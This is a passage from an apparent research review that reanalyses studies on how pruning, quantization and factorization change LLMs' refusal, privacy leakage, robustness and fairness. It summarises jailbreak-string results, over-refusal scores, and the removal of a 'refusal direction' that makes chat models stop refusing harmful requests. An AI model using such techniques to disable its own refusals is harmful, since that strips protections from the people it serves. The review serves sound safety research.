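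Refusals cannot explain the improvement, because none of the compressed copies refused more than 1.4% of these prompts. The evidence from a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, is even stronger. After factorization, its refusals fell from 5.3% to 0.1%, but its leakage also fell, from 0.44% to almost nothing. Asante and colleagues attribute the drop in leakage to lost capacity for storing exact sequences, and their results support this explanation.

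The test of disclosure in conversation has three versions. The prompt contains either no examples, examples of a model refusing to reveal personal details, or examples of a model complying.

| Copy of Llama-2 13B | No examples: leaked | Refusing examples: refused | Refusing examples: leaked | Complying examples: refused | Complying examples: leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.7% | 49.3% | 3.3% | 32.9% | 33.5% |
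| SVD-70 | 47.3% | 49.0% | 23.6% | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| SVD-50 | 56.6% | 40.8% | 29.2% | 18.3% | 29.5% |
| FWSVD-70 | 26.3% | 48.3% | 13.3% | 32.2% | 34.3% |
| FWSVD-50 | 49.2% | 27.4% | 25.1% | 18.3% | 29.5% |
| BASEL-70 | 42.0% | 8.9% | 21.4% | 5.9% | 30.9% |
| BASEL-50 | 42.4% | 2.3% | 27.3% | 1.5% | 32.6% |

Every compressed copy leaked far more than the original in the first two versions. In the third, leakage stayed near 30% and fell slightly in most copies. The paper gives SVD-50 and FWSVD-50 the same last two entries, to two decimal places, so one pair may be a copying error.

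### Testing the explanation

Asante and colleagues attribute the extra leaks to weakened safeguards, and the small fall in the third version to weakened instruction following.

Lost refusals do not explain why SVD-70 leaked more than the original. With refusing examples in the prompt, it refused as often as the original but leaked seven times as much. Among the prompts it did not refuse, it leaked details 46% of the time, compared with 7% for the original. If lost refusals caused the extra leaks, BASEL-70 should have leaked more than SVD-70, because it had lost most of its refusals, but it leaked slightly less.

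Lost refusals are an even weaker explanation for the increase in leakage in the version without examples. The original model refused only 2.4% of those requests, so losing every refusal could add at most 2.4 percentage points of leakage, but the increases were between 21 and 51 points. An uncompressed Llama-2 base model with seven billion weights refused only 0.4% and leaked nothing, which shows that a model can avoid leaking details without refusing. It might give a wrong number, change the subject or continue the text differently.

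The researchers could reply that "safeguards" include evasions that their refusal count missed. They would need to read the answers to check this, but a base model has had no chat training to teach it such evasions.

Their mathematical argument does not settle the matter either. It starts from a pattern of activations, *v*, that triggers refusal, and writes it as a sum of the layer's output patterns:

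*v* = λ<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub> + … + λ<sub>r</sub>*u*<sub>r</sub>

If compression keeps only the first *s* output patterns, the layer's closest approximation to *v* has a squared error of λ<sub>s+1</sub>² + … + λ<sub>r</sub>². For example, if *v* has a squared length of 1 and coefficients of 0.8 and 0.6 on two patterns, dropping the second gives a squared error of 0.36. Dropping more patterns can only increase the error. This is correct, but it applies equally to any pattern the layer produces, including one that helps the model repeat a phone number. It therefore gives no reason to expect compression to damage the model's ability to refuse more than its ability to disclose.

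There is also little evidence that compression weakened instruction following. Weaker instruction following should reduce leakage when the prompt contains complying examples, but FWSVD-70 leaked slightly more than the original. SVD-70 leaked two points less, but it also refused 11 points more often, which could account for the difference, and it followed the refusing examples about as well as the original. A separate test of instruction following, such as MT-Bench, would have helped.

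The increase in leakage without examples is too large to dismiss. Its cause is unknown.

### Is privacy one capacity?

In the same compressed copies, protection of training data improved while protection of details in the conversation got much worse. A single privacy score that averaged the two could make a badly damaged model look unchanged.

One general loss could improve the first score by erasing memorized emails and worsen the second by making a model more likely to repeat whatever is in its prompt. Opposite movements alone therefore do not prove that the two tests depend on different mechanisms. But BASEL-70 leaked less than SVD-70 on both tests, and a single trade-off between the tests would not produce that. If the difference replicates, the compressed models vary in at least two ways that affect leakage.

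Hong and colleagues tested whether quantized copies of Llama 2 Chat leaked personal details and whether they could tell when a word or event was private, such as someone's vote or health problem. At low precision, AWQ increased leakage by about 10% but left the model good at recognizing private information. GPTQ did the opposite. Refusals complicate the comparison because the GPTQ copies refused more often when asked for personal details and less often in the recognition test. Still, "privacy" covers at least recalling training data, disclosing details from a conversation and recognizing what is private, and researchers should test each separately.

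### Robustness

Pruning reduces robustness fairly consistently. Lin and colleagues pruned Gemma-1.1-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with Wanda and SparseGPT, using three sparsity patterns per method, and tested them on TrustLLM. All 18 pruned copies scored 4 to 24 points lower on robustness than their originals. Quantizing the Qwen model to 4 bits changed its robustness score by about one point.

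Asante and colleagues report that low-rank factorization often improves robustness, in that accuracy drops less when questions are reworded. The result depends on the task. When Llama-2 13B had to judge whether two questions were duplicates, the original model's accuracy dropped by 37.5 points, while no compressed copy lost more than 16.4. Six of the nine compressed copies lost more accuracy than the original when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

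Guessing also shrinks the drop, so it could explain some or all of the gains. The paper does not give the accuracy on ordinary questions, which would help rule this out. After SVD-50, Qwen2.5-7B's drop on the duplicate-question task fell from 63.4 points to 0.02. Three compressed copies of Llama each had a negative drop on one task, meaning they did better on the altered questions than on the ordinary ones. One would expect these results from a badly damaged model, but they do not prove that these models were guessing.

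Another possible explanation is that factorization makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its input. The condition number of a matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest, and earlier research linked lower condition numbers to greater robustness. If a matrix has singular values of 4, 2 and 0.1, removing the last reduces the condition number from 40 to 2. To distinguish this explanation from guessing, researchers would need to compare copies that are equally accurate on ordinary questions.

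Refusals can make a model look more or less robust, depending on the measure. Suppose a model gets 90% of ordinary questions and 70% of altered ones right, then starts refusing half of each. If refusals count as errors, its scores fall to 45% and 35%. The model looks half as robust if robustness is measured by accuracy on altered questions, but twice as robust if it is measured by the gap between the two scores, which has shrunk from 20 points to 10.

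Asante and colleagues also tried to locate robustness inside the models. They multiplied each layer's activations by the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much the output would change without those activations, and compared the results for ordinary and altered questions. The difference was always largest in the embedding layer, which turns each token into numbers. This is unsurprising, since the altered wording enters there. They ran this analysis only for robustness and only in uncompressed models, so it provides no evidence on whether robustness shares layers with refusal, privacy or fairness.

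### Why the fairness results conflict

Studies report that compression makes models fairer, less fair or neither. Some of the disagreement comes from counting broken text as harmless. *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested 140 compressed copies of two Llama-2 models and two chat models derived from them. Each copy continued potentially offensive prompts, and other software rated the results. As magnitude pruning removed more weights from Llama-2-13B, its toxicity rating fell almost to zero because its output was no longer language. On multiple-choice tests of stereotyping, which don't require fluent text, bias stayed the same or increased under the other pruning methods.

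Guessing creates a similar problem in multiple-choice tests. Rath and Maliakkal asked every question five times and selected the questions on which the uncompressed model never chose the stereotyped answer. After Wanda removed 70% of the weights, the pruned models each gave at least one stereotyped answer to between 48% and 59% of these questions. Rath and Maliakkal describe this as newly emerged bias.

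But each question had three options. A model that guessed at random on each of five tries would choose the stereotype at least once on 1 − (2/3)<sup>5</sup>, or 87%, of the questions. A model that guessed once and repeated its answer would choose it on 33%. The results lie between these figures, and the models now answered "unknown" only 27% to 34% of the time, close to the one in three that guessing would produce. They could plainly no longer recognize when a question lacked enough information. That is a serious fault, but it could arise without any new bias toward stereotypes.

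Mistral-7B after 50% pruning with Wanda provides better evidence of real bias. Its answers were stereotyped 52% of the time, well above chance, and the share rose in all five categories tested, including from 28% to 59% for questions about wealth and class. The finding is strong for Mistral but does not extend to the other two models.

Averages also hide opposite changes for different groups. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 compression methods on three models with eight or nine billion weights. One of its benchmarks, WinoBias, tests whether a model links men and women with stereotyped jobs. After 3-bit quantization with OmniQuant, Llama-3.1-8B's preference for stereotypes rose by about six points for men and fell by about four for women, leaving the average nearly unchanged. Removing 15% of the model's layers had a similar effect, with changes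 of about +7 and −9 points.

Their most extreme examples are less reliable. Bias about people with Down's syndrome rose by 37.5 points in one compressed model, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −17.3 to +74.4. Bias about secretaries fell by 53.1 points in another model, with an interval from −77.7 to −14.1. Even an interval that excludes zero is weaker evidence when researchers have picked the most extreme results from many small groups. The opposite changes for men and women are more convincing because they are based on larger groups.

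Xu and colleagues also found uneven changes. An 8-bit quantizer increased Llama-2-13B's age bias by 9.4 points and slightly reduced its bias about combinations of race and gender. On another measure of fairness, the original model predicted standard English better than African American English. Compression made predictions worse for both and did not close the gap.

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, identify further reasons for the conflict. Earlier studies used different datasets and read answers in different ways. Some researchers might take the option with the most probable next token, while others might let the model write freely and search the text for its choice. If the search fails, researchers may drop the answer or count it as a refusal. Hua, Lotfi and Chen avoided this by scoring every listed option by its probability,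 so each model always had an answer. They tested 50 quantized models on 13 datasets. After correction for multiple comparisons, only 11.4% of the changes in average bias were statistically significant, and increases were about as common as decreases.

### Answers that flip while the average stays still

Individual answers can also change while the average stays stable. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) defines a flip as an answer that changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by no more than about 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

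Dutta and colleagues use the margin, the difference in probability between a model's first and second choices, to explain why so many wrong answers become right. Models tend to have smaller margins when they are wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more often than right ones. One kind of 4-bit quantization changed 5.0% of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2's right answers on MMLU and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

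Suppose a model answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly before compression. After compression, 30 right answers would become wrong and 53 wrong answers would change. If about four in ten of those 53 changed to the right option, the model would gain 21 right answers. Accuracy would fall by only 0.9 points, though 51 answers would have switched between right and wrong.

Hua and colleagues found the same in tests of bias. On one benchmark of conversations, 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased with no significant change in the average. That figure may be too high, because another model assigned the labels, and it wrongly labeled many responses as biased on two similar benchmarks. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, which didn't need a model to label the responses, the rate was 13% to 14%. Uncertain answers flipped most often. When the researchers trained models to be less certain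 before quantizing them, more answers flipped, which suggests that uncertainty is a cause.

Some flips have causes other than compression. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) first measures how many answers change from merely restarting a model, running it on different software or processing its prompts in different batches, then counts only the flips above that level. Researchers who study refusal or privacy could easily do the same.

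Flips also seem to follow the overall size of the change in a model's probabilities. *Total variation* measures this change as half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If an original model gives three options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a compressed copy gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the total variation is 0.1. In one set of comparisons, *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) found that the flip rate was 97% to 99% of the average total variation.

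When compression is used as a lesion, a capacity can look fragile simply because its benchmark contains many questions on which the original model was nearly undecided. If a model is nearly certain when it refuses bomb-making requests but undecided on questions about stereotypes, the same disturbance will change more of its fairness answers, even if both capacities use the same weights. Similarly, the items closest to the threshold failed first in Bullinaria's small networks. Researchers can check for this effect by comparing questions on which the original model was equally certain.

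### Small models and compressed ones

Lin and colleagues also asked whether it is better to compress a larger model or train a small one from scratch. The 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged about 63% to 64% across ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness, while four models with 360 to 500 million weights averaged between 45% and 52%. The researchers conclude that the compressed models do better in every category, but in their own results the smallest model, SmolLM2-360M, scored 48.6% on privacy and the quantized Qwen models scored only 39% to 41%.

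The average is a poor guide because the fairness scores are strange. Uncompressed Qwen2.5 models scored 72% on fairness with 1.5 billion weights, but 30% with three billion and 28% with seven billion. The 1.5-billion model looks much more trustworthy than the seven-billion one by the overall average, although it scores lower on ethics and about the same on privacy.

Pruning produced an even stranger result. When Wanda removed two of every four consecutive weights from Llama-3.1-8B, the scores changed as follows:

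| Capacity | Original | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 36.0% | 72.0% |
| Robustness | 71.6% | 47.3% |
| Privacy | 49.2% | 42.2% |
| Ethics | 81.3% | 59.6% |

This model's high fairness score may reflect damage, rather than show that fairness is separate from the other capacities or in conflict with them. It was the worst of the six pruned Llama models on the other three measures, and none of the other five scored above 47% on fairness. Part of the fairness test consists of requests for opinions on subjects where the model should not take sides, so a model too damaged to express a preference might do well on it. Lin and colleagues published only the averages for each category, so nobody can check this explanation without the individual test results.

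They also trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the seven-billion-parameter model, and its four scores rose by 0.9 to 2.5 points. The student began as an independently trained model, so this is not a lesion of the teacher. They did not report a version trained on the same examples without the teacher, so the examples themselves might account for the gains.

### The evidence by capacity

In the table below, strength refers to the evidence for the direction of change. None of these studies shows which mechanism caused it.

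| Capacity | Method | Direction of change | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 8-bit quantization | Little change in averages | Strong: Hong and colleagues and Lin and colleagues agree across several models |
| Refusal | 3-bit GPTQ | Worse | Moderate: a large loss in one chat model, along with general instruction following |
| Refusal | Low-rank factorization | From no change to almost complete loss | Weak: one base model without chat training |
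| Privacy: training data | Low-rank factorization | Better | Strong: two model families, and refusals do not explain it |
| Privacy: details in conversation | Low-rank factorization | Much worse, except when the prompt contains examples of disclosure | Moderate: large effects under three methods, but one model |
| Privacy: details in conversation | Low-bit quantization | Worse with AWQ, better with GPTQ | Weak: one model, with changing refusal rates |
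| Robustness | Pruning | Worse | Strong on TrustLLM: all 18 copies in Lin and colleagues |
| Robustness | Low-rank factorization | Mixed, often a smaller accuracy drop | Weak: guessing could produce the gains |
| Fairness | Pruning | No consistent direction | Strong that results vary by model; moderate for real harm in Mistral-7B |
| Fairness | 4-bit quantization | Little average change, but many flips and opposite changes between groups | Strong: 50 quantized models, mostly 4-bit, in Hua and colleagues |

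## Do published compression results contain a double dissociation?

Published compression results contain many double dissociations, but none of those examined here is good evidence that two of the four alignment capacities have separate mechanisms. UNICOMP, the comparison by von Rad and colleagues, is the best source because it applies many kinds of damage to the same two models. One pair of its compressed copies passes the crossover test by a wide margin, but the result depends on a fairness measure that a badly damaged model can pass by guessing. The counts, correlations and error estimates below are this report's calculations from UNICOMP's tables, unless credited to von Rad and colleagues.

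### Seventeen compressed copies

Von Rad and colleagues mainly tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba. They made seven pruned or quantized copies of each:

- Wanda and SparseGPT each removed half the weights in two ways, either wherever the method chose ("50%") or two from every four consecutive weights ("2:4").
- AWQ and GPTQ stored the weights in 4 bits.
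- SmoothQuant stored both weights and activations in 8 bits.

Three distilled students, two from Llama and one from Qwen, bring the total to 17. The crossover tests below leave them out because retraining changed their weights.

Von Rad and colleagues express each score as a percentage of the original model's, then average these percentages to get a retention score for each capacity.

They also asked whether copies that keep their general performance (knowledge, reasoning, multilingual ability and instruction following) keep their other capacities too. They ranked all 17 copies by general performance and by each of the other capacities, then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match and −1 if one reverses the other.

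| Capacity | Correlation with general performance | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 0.86 | Yes |
| Fairness | 0.36 | No |
| Privacy | 0.33 | No |
| Safety, which includes refusal | −0.04 | No |

Von Rad and colleagues conclude that good performance does not guarantee safety, fairness or privacy. This is sound advice for engineers, but weaker evidence that these capacities are independent of general performance. With 17 copies, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.36 runs from roughly −0.15 to 0.72, so the true correlation could be quite strong.

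The reported correlation for fairness also doesn't match the published scores. Averaging each copy's four performance scores reproduces the reported correlations for safety and privacy exactly and gives 0.89 for robustness, but it gives −0.21 for fairness. That correlation isn't significant either, so the advice still holds, but its sign differs from the reported one, which is a reason to look closely at the fairness score.

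### A pair that passes the crossover test

Two copies of Llama seem to show that fairness and robustness are separate.

| Copy of Llama-3.1-8B | Fairness retained | Robustness retained |
|---|---|---|
| AWQ | 67.51 | 98.85 |
| Wanda 2:4 | 93.53 | 73.37 |

Wanda 2:4 is 26 points better than AWQ on fairness and 25 points worse on robustness, which meets the crossover condition. If damage could never improve either score, this result would rule out a single resource behind both capacities.

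The other five copies make that conclusion much less plausible. The table lists all seven from the lowest fairness score to the highest, with their accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam.

| Copy of Llama-3.1-8B | Fairness retained | Robustness retained | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | 67.51 | 98.85 | 61.22% |
| SmoothQuant | 69.96 | 98.17 | 58.80% |
| SparseGPT 50% | 70.85 | 92.95 | 48.33% |
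| GPTQ | 77.45 | 97.18 | 61.36% |
| Wanda 50% | 85.03 | 84.27 | 40.59% |
| SparseGPT 2:4 | 90.34 | 82.30 | 28.27% |
| Wanda 2:4 | 93.53 | 73.37 | 27.57% |

Across the seven copies, robustness falls almost steadily as fairness rises. In 20 of the 21 possible pairs, one copy is fairer and the other is more robust. The exception is the pair of GPTQ and SparseGPT 50%, where GPTQ scores better on both capacities.

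Kendall's tau summarizes this kind of pattern. It is the number of pairs in which one copy wins on both scores, minus the number that cross over, divided by the total number of pairs:

τ = (1 − 20) / 21 = −0.905

A tau of 1 would mean that the two scores put the copies in the same order, and a tau of −1 would mean the reverse order. The tau of −0.905 means that a single variable can explain nearly all of the ordering if it raises one score and lowers the other. General damage is the obvious candidate. MMLU accuracy has a tau of 0.81 with robustness and −0.71 with fairness, so copies with lower MMLU accuracy tend to score lower on robustness and higher on fairness.

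This explanation requires fairness to fall under mild damage and then recover under severe damage, because the original model scores 100 on both capacities by definition. A score that measured fairness well would be unlikely to follow that pattern.

### What the fairness score rewards

The fairness score is the average of three parts, and the paper's appendix lists the results for each. The next table shows how much of the score on each part the two copies retained, and how much each part contributes to Wanda 2:4's 26-point lead.

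| Part of the fairness score | AWQ | Wanda 2:4 | Effect on Wanda 2:4's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | 100.4% | 70.4% | −10 points |
| Salary prediction | 8.1% | 86.3% | +26 points |
| Preferences | 94.0% | 123.9% | +10 points |

**Preferences.** According to *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), which uses the same kind of test, a fair model should refuse to answer or avoid a definite choice between two options. When the prompt pushed the model to choose, the original Llama always did, but the Wanda 2:4 version stayed neutral 44% of the time. Von Rad and colleagues think this is probably because it had become worse at following instructions, and its instruction-following accuracy had fallen from 28% to 12%. This part of the score therefore rewards a model for losing the ability to answer.

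*XTRUST* (2024) suggests the same explanation for two uncompressed models, Baichuan and Davinci. Under misleading instructions, stronger models gave biased answers more often, but these two gave them less often, perhaps because they could not follow the instructions precisely.

**Salary prediction.** The model predicts people's salaries, and a statistical test checks whether the predictions are related to sex or race. The score is the test's p-value, the probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong if none existed. TrustLLM, which supplies the test, treats a higher p-value as fairer. The appendix marks lower values as better, but higher values raise the averages in von Rad and colleagues' fairness score.

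A p-value is a poor measure of how fair a model is. If two models ignore sex and race, their p-values are about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, so one could have a p-value of 5% and the other 95%. A model that guesses salaries at random also ignores sex and race, so it will usually pass.

This could explain why fairness drops and then recovers. The original Llama's p-value for race was 97.3%. AWQ's was about 0.1%, which suggests that its predictions were related to race but doesn't indicate how strongly. Heavier damage may have made the predictions so erratic that the test could no longer detect a relationship. The individual predictions would show whether this happened.

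**Stereotypes.** Damaged models score poorly on this part. In one test, the model classifies a sentence as a stereotype, the opposite of one, or unrelated. With Wanda 2:4, the model scored 34%, where guessing would give 33%. Another test measures how often the model agrees with stereotypes. That rate rose from 4.6% to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from random answers.

If we measure fairness by the stereotype score alone, the crossover disappears, because AWQ beats Wanda 2:4 on both capacities. Across the seven copies, tau changes from −0.905 to 0.81. But the copies rank in the same order on the stereotype score as on MMLU, so general damage could have lowered both of those scores and robustness too. The positive tau therefore doesn't show that fairness and robustness share a mechanism.

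### Guessing and the floor

Wanda 2:4's MMLU accuracy is 27.57%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A score this close to chance has little room to fall further (a floor effect).

The copy still did better than guessing on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short passage. It was right 48% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But it solved only 4% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, down from 77%. This is too much damage for a useful test of whether fairness and robustness are separate.

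Removing the two worst copies, the 2:4 ones that score near the floor on MMLU, does not solve the problem, because 9 of the remaining 10 pairs still cross over. Wanda 50%, for example, answers 41% of MMLU questions correctly, and it beats AWQ on fairness but loses to it on robustness. Its whole fairness advantage comes from the salary test. Researchers therefore need to check what raises the score on each measure, as well as whether the model can still answer questions.

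### The same test on Qwen

Compression damaged Qwen less than Llama. Qwen's worst compressed copy answered 54% of MMLU questions correctly, well above chance. If the Llama result reflected separate mechanisms that many language models have, one might expect the same result in Qwen.

| Copy of Qwen2.5-7B | Fairness retained | Robustness retained |
|---|---|---|
| AWQ | 102.57 | 101.57 |
| Wanda 2:4 | 75.05 | 97.38 |

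AWQ beats Wanda 2:4 on both capacities, so this pair doesn't cross over. Of the 21 pairs of Qwen copies, 9 cross over and 12 do not, which gives a tau of 0.14, so the strong reverse ordering no longer holds.

This is what one would expect if severe damage caused the Llama pattern, but Qwen is not a very sensitive test. Its robustness scores all lie between 96 and 104, so small errors could easily change their order. Also, two of the three fairness averages for the original Qwen don't match the individual results they summarize. Recalculating them lowers AWQ's fairness retention from 102.57 to about 96 but doesn't change the order of the seven copies, so tau stays the same.

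### Safety against fairness

Another pair of Qwen copies does cross over, this time between safety and fairness.

| Copy of Qwen2.5-7B | Safety retained | Fairness retained |
|---|---|---|
| AWQ | 93.13 | 102.57 |
| SmoothQuant | 96.33 | 67.00 |

The fairness gap is 36 points, but the safety gap is 3.2. About three-quarters of the safety gap comes from XSTest, which measures over-refusal. AWQ scored 49.5% on its 200 prompts and SmoothQuant scored 53.5%, a difference of eight answers.

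If the two copies' answers were independent, a difference between two scores near 50% on 200 prompts would have a standard error of about five points. With the jailbreak and misuse tests included, the standard error of the whole safety gap is about 3.2 retention points, as large as the gap, so sampling error alone would produce a gap at least this big about a third of the time.

Both copies answered the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt could give a more precise result. Von Rad and colleagues have released code that lets other researchers regenerate and rescore the answers. Their paper gives 95% confidence intervals for the performance scores but not for safety, fairness, privacy or robustness.

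The jailbreak scores are also uncertain because an automatic classifier labeled each answer as harmful or not, and its labels matched a human's on only 8 of 13 jailbreak answers in a check. It made mistakes on unusual formats, such as refusals with numbers in place of letters. Von Rad and colleagues argue that this affects comparisons between models less, because the same classifier scored them all. That holds only if each copy produces unusual formats about equally often, and a damaged copy may well produce more.

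Some of the jailbreak scores are also suspiciously alike. Three of the seven Llama copies scored 90.97%, and the Qwen copies pruned by 50% with Wanda and with SparseGPT both scored 35.00%. Matches to two decimal places are surprising on a test with 1,300 prompts, and could be copying errors.

The fairness gap may reflect a real change. It comes entirely from the salary test, where SmoothQuant's p-values were 0.39% for sex and 0.05% for race, compared with 47% and 2.9% for AWQ, so SmoothQuant's predictions were probably related to sex and race. But a crossover requires a reliable difference in each direction, and the safety scores don't show a reliable difference.

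Llama doesn't repeat the pattern either. There, SmoothQuant beats AWQ on both safety (101.90 to 98.03) and fairness (69.96 to 67.51).

### How many crossovers would chance produce?

Suppose two scores are completely unrelated, and each copy in a pair is equally likely to have the higher score on either. There are four equally likely outcomes:

1. Copy A wins on both scores.
2. Copy B wins on both.
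3. A wins on the first score and B on the second.
4. B wins on the first score and A on the second.

The last two are crossovers, so half of all pairs should cross over by chance.

UNICOMP's scores for safety, fairness, robustness and privacy give six pairs of capacities. With 21 pairs of copies for each of two models, that makes 6 × 21 × 2 = 252 comparisons. Chance would produce about 126 crossovers, and the published scores contain 135 (75 for Llama and 60 for Qwen).

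A crossover that reflects how language models in general are organized should appear in both Llama and Qwen. If the two models were unrelated, about a quarter of Llama's 75 crossovers, or 19, would appear in Qwen in the same direction by chance. The actual number is 16, so there is no sign of a common pattern. Some crossovers could still be real, because Llama and Qwen may be organized differently.

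The 252 comparisons come from only 56 scores, so they are far from independent, and the small excess over 126 means very little. The privacy scores are also flawed, because von Rad and colleagues' average includes two measures of how often a model disclosed email addresses and counts more disclosure as *better* privacy. Reversing those two measures changes the order of the copies but leaves the total at 135.

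The reverse ordering of the Llama copies on fairness and robustness is probably not due to chance. Seven copies can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and only 14 of those would give a tau at least as far from zero as −0.905, a probability of 0.28%. Searching all 12 combinations of model and capacity pair raises the probability of finding such a tau somewhere to at most about 3%. The way fairness is scored in damaged models is a more likely cause than separate mechanisms.

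### A more convincing crossover

The strongest double dissociation in UNICOMP is between knowledge and reasoning, both tests of general performance. Von Rad and colleagues found that compression usually harms reasoning more than knowledge. After Wanda pruning at 50% sparsity, Llama retained 84% of its knowledge score but only 40% of its reasoning score. By itself, this is a single dissociation, and reasoning problems may be easier to disrupt because one mistake can spoil a long solution.

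They suspected that the calibration data was partly responsible, so they replaced SparseGPT's usual web text with examples from two sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions. The pruned Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 37% to 55%, still well below the unpruned model's 77%.

With Qwen, changing the calibration data produced a crossover.

| Copy of Qwen2.5-7B | HellaSwag | MATH-500 |
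|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.40% | 75.60% |
| SparseGPT 50%, web text | 75.35% | 43.20% |
| SparseGPT 50%, reasoning examples | 71.12% | 59.00% |

The copy calibrated on reasoning examples scores 15.8 points higher than the other copy on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder mathematics problems, and 4.2 points lower on HellaSwag, which tests choosing sensible endings. The MATH-500 gap is about five standard errors. The HellaSwag gap is roughly seven, despite being smaller in points, because that test has about 10,000 questions. Both copies score well above chance on HellaSwag, and a model can rarely guess the answer to a MATH-500 problem.

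This crossover is much harder to dismiss than the ones between alignment capacities, but it doesn't show that mathematics has its own part of the network. SparseGPT adjusts the weights it keeps, so some of the gain could come from fitting the model to mathematics problems rather than from keeping the weights the model already used for them. Von Rad and colleagues report one result for each kind of calibration data, and another sample of web text might have produced a somewhat different HellaSwag score.

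Both copies came from the same model and were pruned by the same method, with the same share of weights removed. Changing the sample text was enough to produce a double dissociation, so it is risky to attribute the usual differences between Wanda, AWQ and GPTQ to the model alone.

Von Rad and colleagues also tried more localized damage in Llama. They pruned either the attention layers, the other main type of layer, the first half of the network or the second half, removing 9.62% of all weights each time. Every copy kept at least 93% of its knowledge score but no more than 21% of its reasoning score, so the location of the damage made little difference. They report only performance scores for these copies and for the recalibrated ones, so neither experiment tests whether refusal, privacy, fairness and robustness can be damaged independently.

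## What do internal measurements say about shared mechanisms?

Measurements inside language models suggest that recognizing a harmful request and refusing it are partly separate steps, and that different kinds of refusal share much of the refusal step. They also suggest that safety and general ability use many of the same weights. For most pairs among refusal, privacy, fairness and robustness, there is little or no direct evidence about whether the two share mechanisms. The main internal explanation for why compression weakens refusal also has serious problems.

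One big advantage of internal measurements over benchmark scores is that a researcher can change one pattern of activations and see how the answers change, instead of damaging a whole model and working backwards from its scores.

### Estimating a refusal direction

At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of activations, 4,096 of them in Llama-2-7B. One can think of the list as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that one direction in this space controls whether a chat model refuses. Chhabra and Khalili looked for that direction in compressed models:

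1. They recorded activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each token after the instruction. These final tokens are formatting markers that show where the user's message ends.
2. For each layer and token position, they took the mean activation on harmful prompts and subtracted the mean on harmless ones.
3. They tested the resulting candidates on 32 more prompts of each kind and kept the one with the strongest effect on refusal.

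Suppose a model had only two activations, with means of (5, 2) on harmful prompts and (1, 2) on harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so the direction lies entirely along the first activation. The direction's source is the layer and token position of the winning candidate.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers use two tests to check whether the direction affects refusal or only accompanies it. In the necessity test, they remove the part of the activations along the direction and check whether the model stops refusing harmful requests. In the sufficiency test, they add the direction to the activations on harmless requests and check whether the model starts refusing them.

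A direction that passes both tests causally influences refusal, but other directions may too. In practice, "necessary" only means that refusals become much rarer without the direction. When *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the necessity test, refusals of harmful prompts fell from 68% to 20%.

The tests also don't show what the direction represents. The harmful prompts are mostly the ones the model refuses, so the difference between the averages could reflect the harmfulness of the request, the decision to refuse, or both.

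### The direction in compressed models

Chhabra and Khalili compressed Llama-2-7B Chat and Llama-3-8B Instruct with two pruning methods, Wanda and magnitude pruning, and two quantizers, AWQ and the 8-bit LLM.int8(). They ran Wanda once with ordinary instructions as calibration data and once with harmful requests and Llama-2's refusals. They left out magnitude pruning of Llama-3 because it damaged the model too much.

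In every compressed model, a single direction still passed both tests. The direction's source moved in four of the five pruned models but in none of the four quantized models.

They compared each new direction with the original by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. The last two columns below show the share of 100 harmful requests that a model answered, either as written or with added text designed to defeat refusal.

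| Copy | Source moved? | Cosine with original | Answered, plain | Answered, with added string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2 original** | | | 16% | 9% |
| Wanda, refusal data | Yes | 0.351 | 17% | 13% |
| Wanda, ordinary data | Yes | 0.539 | 17% | 24% |
| Magnitude pruning | Yes | 0.337 | 60% | 35% |
| LLM.int8() | No | 0.996 | Not reported | Not reported |
| AWQ | No | 0.996 | Not reported | Not reported |
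| **Llama-3 original** | | | 1% | 1% |
| Wanda, refusal data | Yes | 0.732 | 1% | 4% |
| Wanda, ordinary data | No | 0.902 | 4% | 13% |
| LLM.int8() | No | 0.990 | Not reported | Not reported |
| AWQ | No | 0.994 | Not reported | Not reported |

Chhabra and Khalili conclude that the shift in direction explains why pruned models are less safe than quantized ones.

### Does the shift explain the loss of safety?

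A shift in the refusal direction probably doesn't explain the loss of safety by itself. Pruning Llama-3 with ordinary calibration data left the direction's source in place and the direction almost unchanged, yet it harmed safety more than pruning with refusal data, which moved the direction further. In Llama-2, refusal data also shifted the direction more and harmed safety less. On the prompts with added strings, the safety gaps between the two kinds of pruning are 11 points for Llama-2 and 9 for Llama-3. Each gap is roughly two standard errors on 100 prompts, but the other attacks give the same ordering or a tie.

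The calibration data may explain this. The refusal calibration data came from the same benchmark as the test prompts, although the prompts were different. Wanda may therefore have kept weights useful for this kind of request, regardless of how the direction changed.

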